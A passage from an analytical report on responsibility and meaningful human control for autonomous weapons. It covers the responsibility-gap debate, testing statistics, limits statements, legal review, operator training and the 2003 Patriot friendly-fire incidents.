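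The defence will also depend on the circumstances. Bo and colleagues point out that automation bias, complicated interfaces and opaque software can all prevent a user from noticing a risk, which makes negligence difficult to prove. An operator has a good defence if their course never mentioned water tanks and their screen showed only "match 0.91". But these facts may never come out at a hearing limited to the manual and the missing abort command.

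### The responsibility gap

In the valley, every defence may succeed. The state calls the strike an accident, the commander relied on a test report, the operator had no time, and the engineer never meant to help anyone commit a crime. Philosophers call this result a responsibility gap.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe a problem with machines that learn. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so in time neither its maker nor its operator can fully foresee or control what it does. Nobody will then be responsible for some of its harmful actions, even though someone would have been if the machine had been simpler.

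Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a stronger conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, the candidates are its designers, the commander who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible, because they built the system to make its own choices and may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly.
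4. The commander is not responsible, because the order did not determine which target the machine would choose.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
6. Since no candidate is left, it is unethical to use such weapons.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists Matthias among several authors who have discussed this objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest development.

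The argument fits some weapons much better than others. Sparrow imagined a machine with something like reasons of its own, closer to a disobedient soldier than to a drone that compares 0.91 with 0.85. Matthias's point about learning does not apply to the munition in the valley if its software stays fixed after launch. Some states have declared they would never use weapons that keep learning in the field.

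The fourth premise looks like the weakest. The commander chose the munition, the valley and the 40 minutes, though not the truck. People are often responsible for starting a process whose details they cannot predict, as when someone lights a bonfire in a dry forest without knowing which trees will burn.

### Three replies, and what each one needs

One reply is that a commander who uses a weapon without understanding it is already at fault, whatever the weapon then does. This moves the inquiry from 14:22 to the day before, when the commander could still have asked where the munition had been tested. The reply also deals with most of the cases that worry Sparrow because, on this view, the commander is at fault for releasing a weapon too unpredictable to understand.

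There are two complications. First, the fault is carelessness, which may be a much lesser wrong than the resulting killing and which the criminal law often leaves unpunished. Second, some commanders do understand the weapon. Suppose one launches it over open desert, knowing that it picks a civilian vehicle in 2 of every 100 flights and having properly judged that risk to be proportionate. If it picks a civilian vehicle on this flight, nobody has done wrong, so nobody is to blame. The same is true when a well-aimed artillery shell goes astray, and few people conclude from this that artillery is unethical. Sparrow's argument depends on a death that would have been a crime if a human had chosen it, so a lawful accident does not support it.

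Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, disagrees with Sparrow and argues that responsibility can be shared and that the military chain of command can settle who holds it. This is plausible for an organisation that already divides decisions among many people. To apply it, an investigator needs a record of who set the threshold, who approved the profile and who accepted the test results. But each person's share may be too small to matter. An engineer who tested a reasonable sample and a commander who trusted a reasonable report may each have done nothing wrong, and sharing responsibility between them would then leave no one to blame.

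A person can also accept responsibility beforehand, for example by signing for everything the munition does inside the marked area. This settles who must answer to the families of those killed, but it does not prove the knowledge or intent that a conviction requires. It is also unfair if the person who signs could not influence the outcome.

A third reply is to make the state that used the weapon pay for the harm it caused, however careful its forces had been. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a similar scheme, which she calls "war torts". The families would need to prove only that this weapon killed their relatives and whose weapon it was. They would not need to show why the software chose the truck, so explainability matters least under this approach. The state would also have a financial reason to find out about the water tanks before the next launch.

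But compensation has a different purpose from punishment. A rich state could treat the payments as a running cost, and a reckless commander would lose nothing. No-fault liability would therefore work better alongside criminal liability than in place of it.

### The nearest human

Armies and companies under pressure to name someone responsible may choose the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

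One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. The valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame went to the operators, although designers had decided what the light would show.

The operator in the valley is in a similar position. "The operator failed to abort" is the easiest finding to record, because the log contains no abort command. The finding is true, but it is a poor explanation unless it also covers what the operator could have done instead. An investigator would need to establish what was on the screen, how long a trained person takes to assess such an image, whether an abort command would have got through, and how many other alerts the operator was handling. If a trained person needs 20 seconds to assess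 the image, the finding concerns whoever decided to allow the operator only eight.

### Putting a number on the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a human contributes to what such a system does. They measure causal responsibility, the actual influence of a person on outcomes, which is not the same as blame. In their example of an autonomous weapon, software classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator who sees this classification makes the final choice. The operator's share is

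Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome (the system engages or does not), Y is the software's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the software's classification is known. If none remains, the operator adds nothing and the share is 0. If the classification gives no clue to the outcome, the share is 1. Since the operator's choice X settles the outcome in this example, X can replace Z in the formula.

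Take software that recommends "engage" for half of all objects and "hold" for the other half. The operator normally follows the recommendation, but departs from it at random 5 per cent of the time. For either recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

H(X | Y) = −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits

The departures go both ways equally often, so the operator still engages half of all objects, and H(X) is 1 bit. The share is 0.286 / 1, or about 0.29.

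A responsibility score of 0.29 is high for an operator who contributes only occasional random errors. A careful operator who overruled the software equally often, but only when it was wrong, would get the same score. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, while one who checked every recommendation against independent evidence and found it correct each time would score 0. The formula measures how far outcomes vary independently of the software, so it counts random mistakes the same way as good judgement. A defence ministry therefore could not cite a high score as evidence of meaningful human control.

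Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their own calculations by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the software is and has a separate source of information. With a fifth of the objects being real targets, they find that:

- if the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times as good it is close to zero;
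- if the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor;
- if the software is three times as good but the operator weighs mistakes very differently from its designers, the share can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50.

These results come from a model rather than from observations of real operators, but they suggest that keeping a human "in the loop" may change very little if the software is much better than the human at the task. Requiring the operator to approve each strike gives the same score as merely allowing a veto, provided that time is not a factor. In the valley, the eight-second limit makes time a major factor.

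The score is also an average over many engagements, so it cannot be used to explain a single one. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older measure, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. If an abort command would have stopped the munition, N is 0 and the operator's responsibility for the strike is 1. But if operators at that control station never abort, their average share is 0. Both figures can be correct, because the first reflects what this operator could have done and the second what operators there normally contribute. A disciplinary hearing that considered only the first would risk making the operator a crumple zone.

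### Tracking and tracing

Since at least 2013, campaigners and many states have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of control they want people to keep over weapons. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* that meaningful responsibility is possible only with such control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of that control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of meaningful human control in 2018. It has two conditions, neither of which requires a person to control the weapon manually.

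The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The commander in the valley had a reason to spare farm workers. If the munition would have dived at a radar vehicle whether or not people were standing beside it, its behaviour did not track that reason. An abort button does not fix this unless the operator can see the people and has time to react.

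The second is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The second condition is easy to miss because an organisation can have both kinds of understanding without any one person having both. Suppose the engineers knew about the water tanks but saw themselves as component suppliers with no responsibility for any strike, while the commander knew who would have to answer for the launch but had never heard of the tanks. Tracing would then fail even though the army as a whole had all the necessary knowledge.

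To apply this condition, an investigator would look for a person who had both kinds of understanding before the launch. Test reports, briefings and training records could provide evidence of this, although attending a course does not prove that someone learned the system's limits. An explanation that engineers produce six months later may show how the strike happened, but it cannot meet the condition, because the commander still launched without that understanding.

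Both conditions are difficult to apply precisely. Tracking is a matter of degree, and people involved in the same attack may have conflicting reasons. Under the tracing condition, an army might be tempted to brief one officer thoroughly, give that officer an impressive title, and then blame them for everything. The condition is more convincing if the officer also has the authority to prevent the weapon's launch.

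### Deciding in advance

An eight-second window leaves people little time to understand what is happening, so some researchers want them to do the thinking earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", a kind of contract that authorises what an autonomous system may do later, when humans can no longer follow or interrupt it. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they become unable to choose.

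Commanders would prepare by working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulation could slow a very fast engagement, or speed up weeks of uneventful underwater surveillance, so that people could follow each decision at a human pace. Devitt's conditions for responsibility are that commanders decide freely, know the circumstances and likely consequences, and can act on their decision. Commanders would also have to plan for what the system will not do, for example by deciding whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

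For the valley, a directive might allow the munition to attack radar vehicles on the road but forbid any attack within 200 metres of a farm building. The inquiry could then compare the strike with the directive. If the munition had attacked within 200 metres of a farm building, the inquiry would turn to the engineers and testers who had said it would not. If the directive did not mention farm buildings, the inquiry could ask why nobody had raised them in a valley full of farms. A directive is more useful than a signature alone because it records what the commander foresaw and accepted.

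Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not very encouraging. After more than 40 years, there is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody had discussed. War is no more predictable than illness. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that planners can restrict it to a few functions they have thought through.

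The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas the commander accepts risks to farm workers who have not agreed to them. The quality of the commander's information therefore matters even more. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant facts cannot make a free decision or bear moral responsibility for it. Before relying on a signed directive, an inquiry would need to see the briefing the commander received.

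Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's term for a somewhat different idea. They start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but leave the method to them. A machine would receive the commander's intent in the same way. They also reject the responsibility gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of such a system. That is true, but it does not show that any one person had the knowledge a court requires. They hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which may suit a claim against the state but is of little help to a prosecutor, who has to charge individuals.

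Their own example shows how a system could exceed its commander's limits without prior approval. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after it has begun. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, and for an ambulance it probably is. If a munition left its marked area during a radio failure and killed someone, approval afterwards could not show that the commander had foreseen or accepted that death.

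## Before use: finding and stating the system's limits

A commander can foresee or accept a risk only after somebody has found out how the weapon behaves and passed the findings on. The weapon's operating limits are the targets, environments, durations and conditions for which testers have shown how well it performs. If nobody has tested the munition over farmland, farmland is outside its limits, even if it would perform well there.

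An army that takes an autonomous weapon's limits seriously defines the weapon's intended use, tests it in representative conditions and searches for failures. It then writes down the limits and has lawyers review the weapon. When the software or its data change, the army has to repeat much of this work.

### Starting from the intended use

The description "destroys enemy radars" is too vague to test. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, describe two ways to define a use more exactly. An army can take a weapon it already has and ask what that weapon could lawfully do in a particular situation. Or it can start from the situation and work out what a weapon would need, such as a certain sensing accuracy or a radio link that survives interference. For the valley, the second method might require the munition to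 distinguish radar vehicles from farm machinery at 500 metres and to receive an abort command while the enemy is jamming. Engineers can test both requirements. Starting from the weapon is quicker, but planners may then describe the valley to suit the munition they own.

The compendium contains 43 fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). Each scenario has variables, such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications, and each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. The uncertain version is probably the most useful for setting limits. Testers can measure how a munition performs with and without farm vehicles in view, but a commander often does not know whether any will be there. A limit such as "Use only where there are no civilians" is therefore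 incomplete without a standard for how recent and how good the intelligence has to be.

The scenarios leave out real weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, which users are supposed to add. They include legal questions but no answers. They can help an army decide what to test, but they contain no performance data. UNIDIR considers them especially useful for states with limited modelling capabilities. It also scheduled four workshops using them for delegates during the GGE's final session, according to the meeting page of the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

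### What 300 clean flights prove

Suppose a new version of the munition makes 300 test flights and never attacks a wrong target. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean series is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a munition attacks a wrong target in 1 per cent of flights, its chance of completing 300 test flights without doing so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is roughly one in 20. After 300 clean flights, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit.

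At a failure rate of one per cent, 1,000 launches of these munitions by the army would lead to about ten wrong attacks, and the test does not rule that out. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 flights without a failure. One failure among the 300 flights would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 290 of the flights were over desert and ten over farmland. A munition that picks a civilian vehicle in 15 of every 100 farmland flights would complete all ten without an error about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The ten farmland flights alone rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. A commander who read an accurate report of "300 flights, no failures" would therefore know very little about the munition's failure rate over farmland.

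Independent trials are also harder to get than the formula suggests. If the software does not change and testers replay one recording 300 times, they will get the same result each time, which amounts to a single trial. Flying past the same three parked trucks all week also yields few independent trials.

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, objects that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way". The worry is justified, but determinism seems the wrong place to draw the line. A large neural network is usually deterministic too once training ends, since the same image gives the same score. A simulated valley contains only what its programmers put there, so if none of them thought of a water tank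 on a raised frame, a million simulated flights will not reveal the error. Simulation is useful for testing a system many times against known difficulties, such as fog or an odd viewing angle, but it is poor at finding unknown ones.

### Trying to make it fail

Random test flights produce an error rate but may never include an unusual object that the software would misidentify. A separate team should therefore try to make the weapon fail. It could drive every machine on a working farm past the camera, fold and raise the radar's antenna, fly at dusk and jam the radio link. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that users of their scenarios begin with baseline conditions and add complications gradually. The same approach works for test flights, because if the munition fails after one change, that change is probably the cause.

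If the software misidentifies 20 of the team's 100 objects, the useful result is the list of those 20, because a commander can compare it with what is in the valley, which an average would not allow. The 20 per cent figure should not be taken as the error rate in the field, because the team deliberately chose difficult objects.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

If a recogniser detects 95 per cent of military objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of all others, its makers could fairly describe it as about 98 per cent accurate. But how much anyone should trust its alerts depends on the share of objects in the area that are military.

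| Among 5,000 objects | 1 in 50 is military | 1 in 5 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts (95%) | 95 | 950 |
| Other objects | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| False alerts (2%) | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95 / 193 = 49% | 950 / 1,030 = 92% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The software is identical in both columns. Where military objects are rare, even a small error rate across the many civilian objects produces more false alerts than correct ones. Yet the last row shows slightly higher overall accuracy there, even though about half the alerts are wrong. A recogniser that never flagged anything would be more accurate still in that setting, at 98 per cent, because it would be right about all 4,900 civilian objects.

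So a commander needs the detection rate, the false-alert rate and an estimate of what share of the objects in the area are military. Testers can supply the first two figures, but the third has to come from intelligence, and it changes during a battle. If the first munitions destroy most of the radars and the farm vehicles stay where they are, a smaller share of the same software's alerts will be correct. Once only 1 object in 200 is military, fewer than one alert in five is correct.

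If 1 object in 50 is military, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, with no loss of detection, for 95 per cent of alerts to be right. By the shortcut above, demonstrating that rate would require testing the system on about 3,000 different civilian objects without a single false alert.

### What to write down

These results are useful only if they reach the commander in a form that fits the decision. The munition in the valley could have come with a limits statement like this one (the figures are invented):

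| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Software and target profile by number; match threshold 0.85 |
| Targets | Radar vehicles with the antenna raised |
| Results over desert | 4 wrong attacks in 200 flights: 2%, and at 95% confidence no more than about 4.5% |
| Results over farmland | 15 wrong attacks in 100 flights: 15%, and no more than about 22% |
| Known confusions | Water tanks on raised frames |
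| Not tested | Snow, dusk, jamming, several munitions at once |
| Bounds | One attack, 40 minutes, a marked area without farm buildings |
| Loss of radio link | The munition breaks off and disarms itself |
| Operator | Needs about 20 seconds to judge an image; the alert allows eight, so plan as if nobody could abort |
| Expiry | Any change to software, profile or threshold; any wrong attack that nobody can explain |

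The entries cover the three kinds of control that Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining: those on how people use the weapon, on the environment, and on how the user can supervise the weapon and intervene. The bounds also match the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, which would have states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own.

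The "not tested" entry is the easiest to leave out, because testers tend to report what they did. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the munition passed in snow or never flew in it. Raw counts matter too, because "15 per cent" could come from 15 failures in 100 flights or from 3 in 20, and a rate based on 20 flights is much less certain.

An investigator can later compare the statement of limits with what happened at 14:22. If the statement ruled out areas with farm buildings, the investigator should ask who drew a search area that contained one. If it approved use over farmland without mentioning water tanks, the investigator should question the testers. The comparison works only if the investigator uses the version of the statement that the commander had that day.

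On 3 September 2026, the GGE's chair said that the revised draft required only that a weapon's capabilities can be understood because actual understanding is difficult to ensure (United Nations transcript). A statement of the system's limits is about the least that such wording could require. Making sure that commanders and operators have learned its contents is a matter of training.

### Legal review, and review again

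Lawyers need these figures to decide whether and where a state may use the munition. Testing therefore has to start before the review, but the lawyers should be involved before the army signs a contract. At the GGE's March session, SIPRI briefed delegates on a report about how states are changing procurement to adopt military AI faster. According to UNODA's description of the event, procurement is when buyers specify requirements for human–machine interaction and when legal reviews take place. One question in the compendium is what data a weapon's makers trained it on. An army may be unable to answer if it did not secure the right to this information when it bought the weapon.

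Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one with the same intended effect. The comparison is fair but demanding, because it requires an error rate for artillery or human pilots in the same valley, which the army may never have measured.

The September negotiations did not produce a common standard of proof, so three hundred flights without a failure could satisfy one government's lawyers but not another's. Before the adoption, Turkey said it expects each state to conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations (United Nations transcript).

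Any change to the software makes it unclear how much of the old evidence still counts, since strictly speaking none of the flights tested the new version. Retraining the recogniser to ignore water tanks may cause it to mistake something else for a radar. People disagree about which changes need a new review. Stop Killer Robots wanted "significant" removed from the December draft because it considered the word too permissive. The chair later settled on "material", finding "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

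Measuring a change's effect can settle some of these disputes better than refining the wording. Suppose engineers propose lowering the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. They still have the scores of the 5,000 objects in the left-hand column of the earlier table, so they can recount the alerts at the new threshold. If the recogniser now flags 97 of the 100 military objects and 147 of the 4,900 others, the share of alerts that are right falls from 49 to 40 per cent. A change that looked minor would then need review under any of the proposed wordings. Rerunning stored tests takes little time, so engineers have no good reason to skip it after an update. It cannot replace new flights, though, because the stored tests include only objects the testers already knew about.

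### How weapons end up outside their limits

A munition can end up operating outside its limits without any change to its software, for example when the harvest begins and machines that testers never saw appear in the fields. A commentary on the Hungarian site Corvinak explains that a trained model predicts accurately only when new data have characteristics similar to those of its training data. Somebody therefore has to check before each use whether the valley still resembles the test range, because a statement made in the spring may no longer apply in August.

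The enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. In a valley with 100 vehicles, 20 of them military, the recogniser from the earlier table produces about 19 correct alerts and 1.6 false ones. If the enemy adds 20 decoys that always fool it, the share of alerts that are correct drops from 92 to 47 per cent. The test results were correct, but nobody was trying to deceive the software during the tests. A strike on a decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a farmhouse, the strike may also kill the people inside.

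An enemy can also deceive a weapon system through its data links. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a tank crew member who relies on a usually reliable data feed. An enemy secretly takes over the feed and inserts false civilians in front of a military building, where real civilians happen to be walking. The soldier holds fire and is right to do so, but only by luck, because the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty. A feed's past reliability does not show that it is still reliable after someone else takes control of it.

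Devitt also considers a drone that normally identifies targets using three sources: its own image recognition, an operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If the drone loses communications, it has only its camera and software, and may have to withdraw. A statement of the system's limits should give separate results for this condition, because results obtained with all three sources do not apply to the camera and software alone.

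If a weapon keeps learning after its release, the statement of its limits soon becomes out of date. The December draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Under this rule, an army can still use experience to improve the weapon by collecting images from each flight, retraining the recogniser at a base, testing the result and releasing it as a new version with a new statement. The munition then adapts more slowly, but somebody always knows which version is flying and how it performed in testing.

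Corvinak points out that mass-produced weapons share nearly identical software, so an error can occur across all of them, and that people should assess the combined risk when several are used together. For example, ten munitions might search one farm, each with a 15 per cent chance of picking a civilian vehicle. If their errors were independent, one or two wrong attacks would be likely and ten almost impossible. But if all ten detect the same water tank from similar angles, they may all dive at it, a risk that the average error rate per munition does not show.

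Weapons can also affect one another. Smoke from the first strike may change what the next munition's camera records. Two munitions may also select the same truck, and the second may arrive as people run to help. Tests of single munitions cannot reveal such effects, so if ten different systems each pass alone, the 45 possible pairs remain untested.

### Knowing the odds and controlling the weapon

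Devitt argues that operators have meaningful control of a weapon only if they know that it is reliable and suited to its context. Devitt compares two archers. An expert judges the wind, waits for a lull and shoots. A novice may want to hit the target just as much, but shoots rashly and lacks the skill to guide the arrow there, so we would call a bullseye luck.

A commander who launches over farmland with only the desert figures is in the novice's position. The munition may well find a radar, but even with an order, a signature and a working abort button, the commander has no good reason to expect it to avoid hitting the farm trucks.

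The argument is persuasive up to a point, but knowledge is a high standard. In the story about the tank, the soldier's belief is true and well-founded, yet many philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. It would be harsh to conclude that the soldier was not in control of the decision to hold fire, and harsher to discipline the soldier if, through bad luck, the same belief had turned out false. Devitt mentions that one response to such cases is to stop requiring knowledge for a belief to be justified, which suits an inquiry better. Boulanin and colleagues set a more workable standard by requiring "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack, along with the ability to limit those effects.

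That ability matters because knowledge alone does not give control. A commander who knows that 15 in 100 flights over farmland end in a wrong attack, but cannot shorten the flight or move the search area, can only choose whether to launch. The comparison with archers is also imperfect, because archers learn from their own shots, while commanders mostly depend on testers' reports, which are only as reliable as the flights they are based on. Whether reliable performance could remove the need to explain the software's decisions is a separate dispute.

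### No time to test

Armies at war may object that such testing is practical only in peacetime. The enemy changes its vehicles and jamming within weeks, a realistic test would need a battlefield, and soldiers die while engineers test the system. The objection deserves a serious answer because delay can also lead to civilian deaths if the alternative is heavier artillery.

Part of the answer is that a short test can justify limited use. Sixty flights over desert without a failure take a fifth as long as 300 and put the failure rate there below about 5 per cent. On that evidence, an army in a hurry can use the munition in the desert and keep it away from farms until it knows more. Having little time to test is a reason to set tighter limits and does not justify leaving them blank.

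Testing may also take less time than its critics assume. *GAO Advises DOD On Improved Weapon Systems Testing* (Briseño, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Pentagon to involve testers early in development so that it could deliver weapons faster. The advice concerns weapons in general, but the same reasoning applies to autonomous ones. If a system confuses its targets with water tanks, the problem is cheaper to fix while engineers are still collecting training images than after the army has bought 10,000 munitions.

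Armies should use data from combat, but it is a poor substitute for testing because people near the target bear the risk while the system's limits are being found. Combat data is also unreliable. In the valley, the damage report recorded the farm truck as a destroyed radar vehicle, so an engineer who used the report to update the error rate would have counted the strike as a success.

If realistic testing is impossible for a weapon, nobody can anticipate its effects near civilians, and the objection becomes an argument against using it there. An army might still use the weapon against warships far from any civilian vessel, because the army would need less evidence there to be reasonably certain that no civilian will die.

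## Before use: training people to know the limits

An accurate statement of a weapon's limits protects no one if the commander and the operator have never learned its contents. Governments accept this in principle. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its training provision, under which states should train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use to "sufficiently understand" what the systems can and cannot do. A ministry could claim to meet this provision even if it only counted course certificates.

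### What familiarity consists of

People who are familiar with a weapon have a working mental model of it, have seen it fail, and know when to stop it or refuse to use it. A course can easily provide one of these without the others.

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, and it is useful if it lets them predict what the system will do next. For the munition in the valley, the model might be that the software compares outlines with a stored profile, regardless of who is using the vehicle. Instructors can teach this by changing one thing at a time, such as the height of an antenna or the angle of view, and letting trainees see how the score changes. They can then test trainees by showing them a new scene and asking for a prediction before running the software. This tests more than recall of the manual, since a trainee who has memorised it may know that the threshold is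 0.85 without knowing that a water tank will exceed it.

Operators gain little experience of failures in ordinary service. If the munition attacks the wrong target in 2 of every 100 desert flights, an operator who supervises 30 flights has a 55 per cent chance of never seeing it happen (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and would then conclude from experience that the munition does not make mistakes. Instructors therefore have to show operators failures, using images from test flights that went wrong. They can then include an unannounced failure in a routine exercise and record who notices and how quickly.

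Knowing when to refuse or stop takes some technical knowledge, such as whether an abort command still works once the munition has started its dive. It also depends on the organisation, because a junior soldier needs to know who may question a launch order and what happens to people who do. An examiner can test this by ordering a launch into a search area that contains a farm. A trainee who notices the farm and launches anyway understands the weapon well enough, but that knowledge would not protect the farm workers.

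### Operators, commanders and lawyers

Operators need the most detail about the controls: which mode the system is in, what each alert means, and what a given command will do in that mode. Commanders can leave much of this to the operator, but because they choose where the system operates and for how long, they need to know its error rates for the terrain, what it is known to confuse, and which changes would make the test results out of date.

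The US Army already has a routine that could show whether both have understood. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe the "back brief", in which subordinates explain to their commander in detail how they will carry out a mission and deal with its risks. Before the launch in the valley, the operator would have had to describe how the munition behaves near farm buildings. The commander could then have noticed a gap in the operator's knowledge or the plan. The routine fails if neither knows about the water tanks, so somebody who has read the test results should attend.

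Legal advisers review the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire. They need to know about failures that change what a rule permits in practice, though they don't need to operate the weapon. For example, if a crew's radar sometimes labels a descending aircraft as a missile, a seemingly unobjectionable rule that lets the crew fire at any missile heading towards it also lets the crew shoot down an aircraft on its own side.

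### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

That happened during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in the early 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, the radar display of a US Patriot battery showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. Its missile killed both men in the Tornado, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants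 Kevin Main and David Williams.

The RAF's inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Among them were these:

- Programmers had based the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit did not show.
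- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.
- The crew's instructors had taught it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, and thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. The psychologist John Hawley, who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at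 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The difference matters for training because instructors can teach a crew to use a minute to check a track, but can teach them little more than a reflex if they have only ten seconds.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the first incident, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby to give people time for a second look before firing, but the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was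 ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts also seem to differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true if Central Command rejected the recommendation.

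In either version, someone lacked a working understanding of the system. If Hawley is right, the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what an ordinary order would do in automatic mode. If Central Command is right, people treated matching reports as independent confirmation, although the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could easily have made the same mistake.

### A problem the testers knew about

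The Army should have expected the misclassifications. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor the units' procedures covered it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley had warned about the dangers of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

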